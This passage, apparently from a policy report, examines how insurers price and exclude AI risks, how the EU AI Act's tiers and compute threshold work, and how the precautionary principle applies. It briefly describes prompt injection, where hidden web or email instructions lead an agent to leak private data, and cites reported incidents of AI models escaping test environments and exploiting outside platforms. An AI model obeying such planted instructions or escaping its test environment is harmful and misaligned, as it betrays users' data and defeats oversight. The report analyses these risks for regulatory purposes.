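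Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, argues from these cases that insurers price hazards competently once they have identified them, even with poor data, and fail when a hazard never occurred to them. That would be encouraging for AI, since insurers already know that a widely used model could fail. But terrorism fits this pattern badly, because insurers knew about terrorist attacks and had already paid for some costing hundreds of millions of dollars, yet failed to imagine one a hundred times larger. A long record of chatbot errors could mislead insurers about an AI catastrophe in the same way.

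### Measured risks that insurers turn down

Some risks are too large to insure even when their probability is known. Suppose engineers know that a dam has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year and that a failure would cost $20 billion. The expected loss is $20 million a year, but an insurer with $5 billion could not pay the claim. Even if it charged ten times the expected loss, it would need a century to collect $20 billion, and the dam might fail in the first year.

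*Accumulation*, in which one cause produces many claims at once, creates a similar problem even when each loss is small. An insurer might cover 1,000 houses, each with a 1 per cent chance of flooding in any year. If the houses are in different river valleys, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If they share a flood plain, it may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 in a single week. The long-run average is ten a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs enough money on hand to pay for every house.

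Robotaxis share this weakness despite their good records. The credibility formula assumes that accidents are independent, which is reasonable for ordinary collisions but not for those caused by a bad update that reaches a whole fleet overnight.

An insurer can also know the average loss precisely and still be unable to sell cover at that price. Suppose half the companies using an AI tool check its work and lose $1,000 a year on average, while the other half don't check and lose $5,000. The insurer knows both figures but can't tell which companies are careful. If it charges everyone the average of $3,000, the careful companies do better without insurance and leave. The remaining customers cost $5,000 each, so the price has to rise to that level, and the careful companies can't find cover worth buying. Economists call this *adverse selection*. *Moral hazard* makes the problem worse, because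 a company that used to check the tool's work may stop once an insurer is paying for the mistakes.

Both problems seem likely with AI. In the Geneva Association's survey, demand for cover was higher among companies that had already suffered severe failures with generative AI, which Jia and colleagues read as a possible sign of adverse selection. According to CSIS, a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that insurers collect little data on how customers use AI and often can't tell whether they use it at all.

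### LeRoy and Singell's reading of Knight

In *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (1987), the economists Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell argued that Knight used "uncertainty" to mean situations where markets fail in this way, because moral hazard or adverse selection prevents anyone from insuring them. On their reading, Knight accepted that people can form subjective probabilities about almost anything.

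Knight's example of the manufacturer fits this reading fairly well. An insurer that promised to cover the losses from a bad decision to enlarge a factory would attract manufacturers with poor plans and give them little reason to run the new factory well. The reading is harder to reconcile with Knight's remark that estimates lack any valid basis for grouping cases. That remark is about evidence, and it would hold even if everyone were honest.

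A law based on LeRoy and Singell's reading would sort AI risks by insurability. A hazard that customers could conceal would count as uncertain, even if it were well measured. A nuclear plant with limited cover would count, at least partly, as a risk. An AI system could also change category when its owner's policy came up for renewal, even if the system itself hadn't changed. This instability is a problem for any law that treats an insurer's refusal as a sign of danger.

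### Capping a loss without pricing it

Insurers can cover part of a risk whose probability they don't know by limiting what the contract pays. Gen Re illustrates this with its hypothetical insurer, which collects $150 million a year from 10,000 cyber policies. An attack on the AI coding assistant that 4,000 of its customers use could cost the insurer $8 billion.

The insurer now adds a *sub-limit*, a lower maximum for one type of loss. Each policy will pay no more than $100,000 for damage through a shared software supplier. This reduces the most the insurer could owe after the attack to 4,000 × $100,000, or $400 million. The insurer can calculate this maximum without knowing how likely the attack is.

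The new maximum is about 267 per cent of a year's premiums. With the expected $50 million of ordinary claims, the total is $450 million, or 300 per cent. Many cyber insurers pass a fixed share of their premiums and losses to a reinsurer, which commonly stops paying when losses reach about 300 per cent of the premiums it received. In the example, the sub-limit keeps losses roughly within that limit even in a disastrous year.

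The insurer can calculate the $400 million figure only if it knows which customers depend on which supplier. Without that information, it knows only that a single event will cost at most $1 billion (10,000 × $100,000), or 667 per cent of premiums. Since insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI, many would have to plan for the higher figure.

Even with the loss capped, the insurer can't work out what to charge without knowing how likely the attack is. If the attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected annual cost of the capped loss is $400,000, or $40 per policy. At 5 per cent, it is $20 million, or $2,000 per policy. An insurer that charges too little will survive the attack, but it may still lose money on the cover.

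The cap also doesn't reduce the damage. If all 4,000 customers lost $2 million each, the insurer would pay $400 million and the customers would bear the other $7.6 billion. Some would pass the cost on to suppliers or clients, and some would go bankrupt. A regulator who saw insurers willing to cover shared AI failures might conclude that the risk was under control, even though they had agreed to pay only a twentieth of the losses.

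Insurers can exclude a loss completely instead of capping it. Lloyd's requires standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks. These losses could be among the most widespread, and there is very little record of them.

### Exclusions in 2026

Most business insurance policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. Under this *silent* cover, a customer may well have a valid claim for an AI loss that the insurer did not consider when setting the price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers' exposure to AI agents is largely unpriced for this reason. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that the exposure is concentrated in cyber insurance, general liability, cover for technology companies' errors, and cover for directors and officers sued over their decisions.

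American insurers now have standard wording for removing generative AI from general liability policies. The wording comes from ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, whose forms appear in most American property and casualty policies. It took effect in January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to use it. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions:

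- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley filed one that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that the insurer could invoke it if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved. According to Hinton, the exclusion also applies to a company's public statements about its AI, so an executive could lose cover for claims that they exaggerated the company's AI capabilities or failed to disclose its use of AI.

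None of these exclusions distinguishes between risks measured from loss records and risks estimated by judgment. An insurer that uses CG 40 47 stops covering both defamatory chatbot answers, which could soon number in the thousands, and a catastrophe that has never happened. Excluding a whole technology is much simpler than working out which of its harms have a usable loss record, and it may be sensible for a one-year policy.

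More insurers are seeking AI exclusions. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for them in 2026, and cites a report in the technology news site The Information that state insurance regulators had approved over 80 per cent of requests by April. CSIS concludes that insurance has in practice become the most important regulator of AI use in the United States, and that insurers are regulating it by withdrawing coverage.

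The evidence doesn't yet support a claim that strong. An insurer that has permission to exclude AI might not do so, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. Hinton reports that the RAND researchers had no data on how many insurers had adopted the standard exclusions, and that the largest group of insurers still offered silent cover. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in July expected insurers to adopt the exclusions soon, but thought it would be unclear how widely they had done so until policies came up for renewal. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers hadn't checked theirs.

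CSIS also relies on a grid of 14 AI hazards and eight types of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded unless the customer buys a special extension. The grid is adapted from work that the insurance broker Aon published in 2023, so it can't show the effect of exclusions that began in 2026, but it suggests that AI cover already had large gaps before then.

Brokers, who are paid to arrange cover, have criticised the broadest wording. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a general AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Some British insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, as Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes. Insurers in the two countries face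 similar technology and have similarly thin records, so factors other than measurement, such as the risk of lawsuits or competition for customers, must largely explain the difference.

### What specialist insurers cover

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Its experts examine a model before offering cover and base the price on how often the model makes errors. Some of its policies pay when the model fails, even if no one brings a legal claim.

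Testing can make a risk measurable before there are any insurance claims. Munich Re covers an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. A lender can run such a tool on past applications and count its mistakes, which gives both the number of events and the exposure. Test results are not loss experience, but the difference matters less when the policy pays for the errors themselves. The method needs a narrow task with checkable answers, so it would be much harder to apply to everything people do with a general-purpose model.

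Other specialists cover different risks. Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's, covers losses from AI errors and from hallucinations, which are false outputs presented as fact. The cyber insurer Coalition covers fraudulent payment instructions, including those that use deepfakes. AXA XL covers companies that develop their own AI against tampering with training data. CSIS puts the upper limit for specialist policies at $25–50 million per customer.

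Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 threats with 26 insurance items, of which 14 offered AI cover, six were older types of insurance and six were exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position, and settled disagreements by discussion. Leung and colleagues conclude that insurers are dividing AI risk by type of loss, with some threats moving into explicit cover while others are being excluded or are left in policies that remain silent on them.

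The authors place three problems outside conventional insurance. The first is an AI agent that can read private data, take in material from strangers and send messages out, because hidden instructions in a web page or email can make it leak that data. The authors think companies should fix this before anyone insures it. The second is deliberately exaggerating a company's use of AI, which insurers exclude for the same reason they exclude other intentional wrongdoing. The third is the dependence of many companies on a few underlying models, which is the only one the authors consider a new problem for insurance.

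The map is based on what insurers advertise, which may differ from what they would pay. If a product page named hallucination, the researchers counted it as covered without seeing the contract. They call their count of covered threats an upper bound. Their 55 threats also overlap a good deal, because the source security catalogues list different routes to the same loss separately.

Insurers would expect different losses from AI depending on which existing records they used. In the databases that the RAND researchers examined, 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. But of 713 public incidents involving the same technology over roughly the same years, 599 concerned misinformation or deepfakes. Hinton observes that most documented harm is therefore of a kind that leads to few of the lawsuits. An insurer using the lawsuits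 would worry mainly about copyright claims against developers, while one using the incidents would worry about fraud and false content.

### Cover for the largest developers

The companies that build the most capable models can buy little insurance relative to the claims they face. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a *captive*, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. A captive can help a business set money aside, but the business still bears all its own losses unless the captive buys reinsurance.

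Kevin Kalinich, an Aon executive, told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford an AI provider's mistake that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Gen Re's example raises the same problem, and a better record of ordinary AI errors would not solve it. Insurers can limit a single severe loss by agreeing a maximum payout with the developer, but a fault in a shared model could also bring claims under the policies of thousands of the developer's customers.

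Developers' contracts leave much of this risk with those customers. OpenAI's standard terms for businesses limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other developers have comparable terms. If a company pays $50,000 a year for a model and the model's mistake costs it $5 million, it could recover at most 1 per cent of the loss from the developer. Developers offer to cover customers against intellectual property claims, but not claims for injury, discrimination or defamation. A small company whose insurance policy excludes AI could therefore recover almost nothing from either its insurer or the developer.

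Some specialists expect these difficulties to ease as the market develops. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also began with very limited cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Jia and colleagues likewise expect more AI risks to become insurable as insurers gain experience.

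The comparison with cyber insurance is reasonable for common losses such as chatbot errors. It is less reassuring about timing, since CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. AI models also change faster than most of the systems that cyber insurers learned to cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, the paper also estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion. A developer with $5 billion of cover would be insured for a twentieth of that damage, the same share as the customers in Gen Re's example.

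## What the tiers of the EU AI Act rest on

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI by how risky lawmakers consider each use. Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine the two. It also doesn't require the probability to come from data, so either an accident rate or an official's guess would satisfy the definition.

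The EU AI Act has four tiers and separate rules for general-purpose models. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together.

| Tier or track | What it covers | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Listed practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases | Nobody may sell or use the system | 2 February 2025, with two additions from 2 December 2026 |
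| High-risk: listed uses (Annex III) | Uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and policing | Risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: regulated products (Annex I) | Safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026, with some exceptions |
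| Minimal | Everything else | None specific to this tier | – |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk (separate track) | The most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* gives the two dates for the high-risk rules, which were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the difficulties with the old timetable to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. The EU therefore postponed the dates because administrative work was unfinished, not because it had a new estimate of the risk.

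### Bans and lists

Lawmakers wrote the list of prohibited practices without estimating how often each one causes harm. The bans on manipulative systems and on systems that exploit people's age, disability or social situation apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The bans on scraping facial images and on reading employees' emotions at work have no such condition. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of the Act's lists, describes the prohibited practices as violating fundamental rights by their nature. On that view, the practice is itself the harm, so lawmakers don't need to estimate how likely it is to cause harm.

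Police use of live facial recognition in public is the exception that comes closest to a calculation. Before using it, the police must consider the probability and scale of both the harm that would follow if they didn't use it and the consequences for people's rights if they did, though the law doesn't require figures.

Evidence of past harm has already expanded the Act's tier of banned practices. The Commission found incidents in which people had used AI to make nude images of real people, including children, and concluded that the existing bans didn't cover the systems used. Lawmakers then banned systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The wide use of these systems and the gravity of the harm were enough to justify the bans without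 a yearly rate of incidents.

Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, also came out of political negotiation. Annex I instead borrows from older product law. Under it, an AI system is high-risk if it is a listed product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety check before sale. Lawmakers often imposed those checks after long experience of accidents, so the classification may rest indirectly on loss records, but the AI Act doesn't refer to any. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that only shortens the wait for a lift, but it still covers software whose failure could trap someone in the doors.

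The lower tiers involve no estimates either. A spam filter is in the minimal tier because it isn't on a list, and some other unlisted systems are much less well understood. The Commission's review considers chatbots that offer emotional support but aren't sold as medical devices. Most of them don't fit any listed high-risk use, so the main requirement is to disclose that they are machines. The Commission is worried enough to monitor them closely, and they are in a low tier even though their risk is unknown.

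### Where past harm could count

The Commission can add a use to Annex III if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. The Act contains no estimate of the risk from the existing uses, so the comparison has no numerical baseline. For example, the review rejected adding AI cameras that detect traffic offences to the list, mainly because a traffic fine is less intrusive than a criminal penalty. That is a reasonable comparison of severity, but it doesn't consider how likely the harms are.

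Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria for these decisions. One is how widely people use the system, and another is whether it has already caused harm or raised "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm. The Commission could divide incidents by uses to get a loss rate, but nothing requires it to. Either documented harm or serious concern can meet the harm criterion, so it doesn't separate measured risks from judged ones.

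The European Commission looked for evidence in the OECD's incident monitor, sorting the 3,791 incidents recorded there between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about a tenth concerned regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission looked more closely at around 30 per cent of the incidents. Roughly two-thirds of those related to prohibited practices, and the rest to the areas in Annex III.

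The review had no figures for exposure, so these counts can't show which uses are most dangerous. Many of the incidents happened outside Europe. The Commission acknowledged that the summaries were often too brief to classify reliably, so it mostly described the results in words such as "substantial part".

The Commission was less careful about what it inferred from a lack of incidents. When one member state asked about AI tutors for people studying independently, the Commission answered partly that it had found no incidents involving them. As with CV-screening tools, that is weak evidence, because learners may never realise that a tutor has taught them badly.

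The Commission also said that a new use must pose a demonstrable risk comparable to that of the uses already listed, and that public concern alone would not be enough. The uses in the original Annex III did not have to pass that test, so two equally risky uses can face different rules because lawmakers thought of only one of them before they finished the Act.

The Commission may remove a use from the list if it no longer poses significant risks and the removal doesn't reduce the overall level of protection. A good record could help support a removal. This is the part of the Act most like the proposal's lighter treatment of measured risks, but it applies to a whole category of systems rather than to an individual company whose product has a good record.

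A company has a different way out under Article 6(3), which exempts systems in a listed area if they don't pose a significant risk. The system must do one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgement;
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

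All four conditions for the exemption describe what the system does, so ten years of use without a complaint would not qualify a system. No system that profiles people can qualify. The Commission can add further conditions, but only with "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems don't pose a significant risk. A loss record could supply that evidence.

### Estimates and incident reports for high-risk systems

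Once a system is in the high-risk tier, Article 9 requires its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to estimate its risks. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluate them, and reduce them until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance.

The provider of a CV-screening tool might cap wrongful rejections at 1 per cent for younger applicants and 1.5 per cent for older ones. It would need to test nearly 4,000 applications from each group to distinguish a gap of half a percentage point from chance. A company with a large store of past applications could do this. But the Act largely lets the provider choose the thresholds, at least until European standards offer more guidance, and Article 9 sets no maximum rate of error or harm.

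Companies that measure their own risks may be tempted to choose a method of calculation that puts their systems in a lower tier. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* calls this "risk hacking". The danger is greatest where regulators have no public loss record to check the result against.

The Act could eventually produce loss records. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The Act therefore provides a common definition of a loss and a duty to report it, both of which incident databases built from news stories lack.

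The incident reports still don't include exposure, the number of times a system is used, so authorities couldn't calculate a rate from them alone. Providers could probably supply that number with little extra work, because high-risk systems must keep automatic logs. Undetected harm is a harder problem to fix, because a provider can't report a discriminatory rejection that neither it nor the employer has noticed.

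The high-risk rules for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, so authorities are unlikely to have several years of consistent reports before about 2030.

### Training compute in place of a loss record

The Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on health, security, rights or society. Probability does not appear in the definition. A model has *high-impact capabilities* if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field progresses.

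Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each *parameter* (an adjustable number inside the model) and each *token* (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would therefore take

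6 × 10¹¹ × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations,

just over the threshold. The full count also includes later training and the generation of artificial training data.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* treats compute as an approximation of capability, and capability as the source of systemic risk. Both assumptions could be wrong. If training methods became three times more efficient each year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 10²⁴ two years later, and a model with that capability would fall below the threshold for presuming systemic risk. Two models trained with the same compute could also differ in danger if one developer had removed texts about dangerous viruses from the training data. The Commission has to update the threshold as technology changes, which addresses the efficiency problem better than the difference between capability and danger.

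The large advantage of compute over a loss record is that a developer can calculate it before anyone uses the model. A regulator who waited for catastrophes to count would act too late. The threshold makes most sense as an easy way to decide which models to examine closely, not as an estimate of how likely they are to cause harm.

A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't create a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A harmless history would therefore do little by itself to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces these criteria, which include the number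 of parameters, the training data, the compute, the model's capabilities and the number of users. The number of users resembles a measure of exposure, but none of the criteria concerns harm that has already happened. Article 7(2), by contrast, includes past harm among its criteria for high-risk uses.

Developers can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign that chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each risk. They may do so in words, such as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, in numbers, such as a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or in a mixture of the two. They then compare the model with risk levels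 they define themselves, mainly by capability, such as whether the model could give a novice serious help with a weapon.

Letting developers describe the likelihood of a risk in words seems sensible when there is no record to support a number, since a precise percentage could suggest knowledge that nobody has. But words make it hard for regulators to compare developers. "Unlikely" might mean one chance in 100 at one company and one in 10,000 at another, and regulators can't use past events to check which company chose the better word.

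This track is the part of the Act closest to the proposal's treatment of judged risks, because its duties apply before any loss occurs. It is milder than a licence, since a developer must notify the Commission that its model meets the threshold but doesn't need permission to release it.

### Where the three systems fall

A robotaxi's driving software can meet the Act's definition of high-risk, since it is a safety component of a vehicle that needs official approval. But Article 2(2) removes nearly all of the high-risk duties for products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, such as those on cars, aircraft, ships and trains. The Act amends those laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI in vehicles. In its review, the Commission expected the Annex I rules to reduce incidents with self-driving vehicles, but for cars any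 reduction will depend on vehicle law.

Vehicle law does contain a number based on loss records. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers EU approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Its suggested benchmark is one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing buses, coaches, lorries and cars. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the American rate of 1.09 that the RAND researchers used.

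No manufacturer could show from road driving alone, before launch, that its vehicle meets that benchmark. By the rule of three, this would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. At the same speed, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on simulations, track tests and arguments about how well these represent real roads. Although the benchmark comes from a measured risk, deciding whether a new vehicle meets it still takes some judgement.

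European vehicle law also combines instruments that the proposal would separate. It sets a performance benchmark and requires motor insurance, as the proposal would for a measured risk, but it also requires official approval before sale. The authorities can compare a robotaxi with human drivers, whose accidents are well recorded, yet they still want evidence before it carries passengers.

However, the split between Section A and Section B doesn't follow the quality of loss records. Medical devices are in Section A, where the Act's high-risk duties apply more directly, although manufacturers have long had to report injuries from them. Vehicles and aircraft are in Section B because they already had their own approval systems, so the best-measured AI risk falls mostly outside the Act's high-risk duties for reasons unrelated to its measurement.

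CV-screening tools fall under Annex III, which covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A tool that only converted CVs into a standard format might qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but one that ranked people by their likely performance could not, because it would be profiling them. CV-screening tools that aren't exempt will face the full high-risk duties from December 2027 despite having almost no loss record, though some insurers already cover discrimination claims over them.

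A frontier general-purpose model falls under the systemic-risk track, and it can also be part of systems in other tiers. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on the model has transparency duties. A recruitment supplier that uses the same model to rank an employer's applicants will have high-risk duties. The Act can therefore apply different rules to different risks from one model, as the proposal requires, but it separates those risks by use and capability instead of by evidence about losses.

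### Ebers's criticism and the argument from rights

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Martin Ebers (2024) argues that the Act is much less risk-based than its supporters claim. He objects that Annex III classifies typical uses in advance instead of assessing each system. A tool that merely finds duplicate records can fall into a listed area, and its provider must then document why the high-risk duties don't apply. He also objects that military robots and self-driving cars are exempt from those duties. The example of cars is a little unfair, since another law regulates them, but the point about duplicate records is a good one.

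Ebers also finds little evidence behind the categories. The Commission admitted before the Act passed that reliable data on AI harms were scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations, some of which suggested answers to respondents. Neither the Commission nor the lawmakers explained how they applied their criteria to choose the original high-risk areas. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, reached a similar conclusion about the Commission's first draft. They found that the Commission had disregarded some evidence from its own consultations, including evidence on whether to regulate AI as a whole or sector by sector.

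Ebers reports that France and Germany lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the compute threshold. That would explain why the threshold was set where it was, but it wouldn't show that the threshold predicts capability poorly. A stronger objection is that models trained with less compute can be just as risky and sometimes perform better. Ebers wants the Commission to use its existing powers to revise the threshold and the high-risk list based on evidence, and to weigh a system's benefits separately against its risks.

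The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, supported this research. The claims of over-regulation therefore deserve careful scrutiny, but readers can check most of Ebers's points against the text of the Act.

Defenders of the lists can reply, even without better data, that a loss rate may be the wrong test. Grozdanovski and De Cooman describe the risks in the draft Act as threats to human rights, which are hard to quantify, and not as measurable threats of physical harm. Ebers agrees that people can't simply rank violations of rights on a scale from trivial to serious, but he concludes that a law based on risk is therefore a poor way to protect rights.

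Averages can hide discrimination against a small group. Suppose a CV-screening tool handles 50,000 applications, 2,000 of them from people over 60, and rejects 200 of the older applicants because of their age. These unlawful rejections are 0.4 per cent of all applications but 10 per cent of those from people over 60. Treating everyone else fairly does not help those 200 people, and the tool could meet a target set for the average while continuing to discriminate.

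This is a good argument against averaging violations or pricing them, but not against counting them. Tests with matched applications would still show a regulator which tools to investigate first and whether a correction had worked, without implying that any rate of discrimination was acceptable.

The argument from rights poses a problem for the proposal. If regulators could measure discrimination by CV-screening tools well enough, the proposal would shift regulation of those tools from requirements before use towards liability and insurance. An employer could then treat compensation for unlawful rejections as a running cost. Anyone who thinks discrimination is wrong even when it is rare would want to keep the requirements before use, however good the loss record became.

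## Precautionary rules for harms without known probabilities

The EU AI Act's bans and its compute threshold restrict companies before anyone has measured how often harm occurs. The idea behind such rules is the *precautionary principle*, which holds that governments may take protective measures before scientists have established a serious harm. It began in environmental law and later spread to food and health. Depending on the version, it can justify measures as mild as funding research or as severe as a total ban.

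### Weak and strong versions

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not justify inaction. The best-known statement of this version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where damage could be serious or irreversible, they agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures". Principle 15 permits action but does not require any particular measure, and it does not cover measures that cost too much for what they achieve.

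Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, an activity may not start or continue until its supporters show that it is safe. The UN General Assembly came close to this in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, which states that activities should not proceed unless people fully understand the potential adverse effects. Nobody fully understood the effects of railways or the internet when they began, so a government that applied that rule literally would have stopped both.

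Some groups support strong precaution for AI. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits sued five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in November 2026 to freeze the development of frontier models.

### The European Commission's guidelines

The EU's founding treaty mentioned the precautionary principle without defining it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gave guidelines for applying it. Officials must first identify a potentially harmful effect and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. They may invoke the principle only if the data are too sparse, inconclusive or imprecise to determine the risk with sufficient certainty.

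Politicians then decide whether to act, because science can't settle how much risk a society should accept. They don't have to wait for scientists to agree, since the Commission wants them to consider a minority view if the scientists who hold it are credible. That would matter for AI, where well-qualified researchers disagree about the worst risks.

The European Commission attaches five conditions to any precautionary measure. It must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, avoid arbitrary discrimination, be consistent with similar measures, be adopted only after officials examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and remain open to review. Officials must not aim for zero risk, and they should consider milder alternatives before a ban. A measure needs no fixed expiry date. It stays in place while the data are inadequate and the risk seems too high, but somebody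 has to keep doing the research that could justify ending it.

The consistency condition is hard to reconcile with the proposal to regulate measured and judged risks differently. When data are missing, the Commission wants measures "comparable in nature and scope" to those in equivalent areas where the data are complete. If a well-recorded hazard that could kill 100 people is controlled only through liability and insurance, a poorly understood hazard of the same size shouldn't automatically need a licence. A supporter of the proposal can answer that the two areas aren't equivalent because the second hazard might be far larger, but that depends on how bad the harm could get, which the absence of a record alone doesn't establish.

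### Pfizer and the antibiotics in animal feed

The EU's Court of First Instance applied the precautionary principle in 2002, in case T-13/99. For years, farmers had added low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists worried that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, and that related medicines could then stop working. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, banned four of these antibiotics in feed. Pfizer, the only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, asked the court to annul the ban.

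The evidence was incomplete, according to Segnana (2002) in *The Precautionary Principle*. A Danish laboratory had warned that resistance could spread, but acknowledged that Denmark faced no acute threat because doctors there didn't yet use the related medicines. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk in Denmark, and thought a full risk assessment impossible without measurements of how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted new evidence of transfer from an experiment on live rats. The committee replied that the experiment added nothing new, but the Council went ahead with the ban.

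The court ruled against Pfizer. It held that public authorities don't need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The data available at the time must adequately support the concern. A risk entails "some probability" of harm, according to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002), but the judges didn't ask anyone to state that probability as a number.

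The judges were stricter about procedure. An authority must normally consult independent experts. It may depart from their advice, because they have no democratic mandate, but it must then give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The judges would overturn its conclusion only for a manifest error. They found the ban proportionate, partly because resistance is almost irreversible once it develops. The Council had also called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation.

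Some AI hazards would pass this test more easily than others. A regulator worried about cyber-attacks by AI models could cite dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, as Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Someone worried about human extinction could cite the same incidents to show that part of the mechanism exists, much as Denmark cited its rats. But a court might reasonably find that evidence too weak, because many more steps lie between a model escaping a test and human extinction than between resistant bacteria in a pig and resistant bacteria in a farmer.

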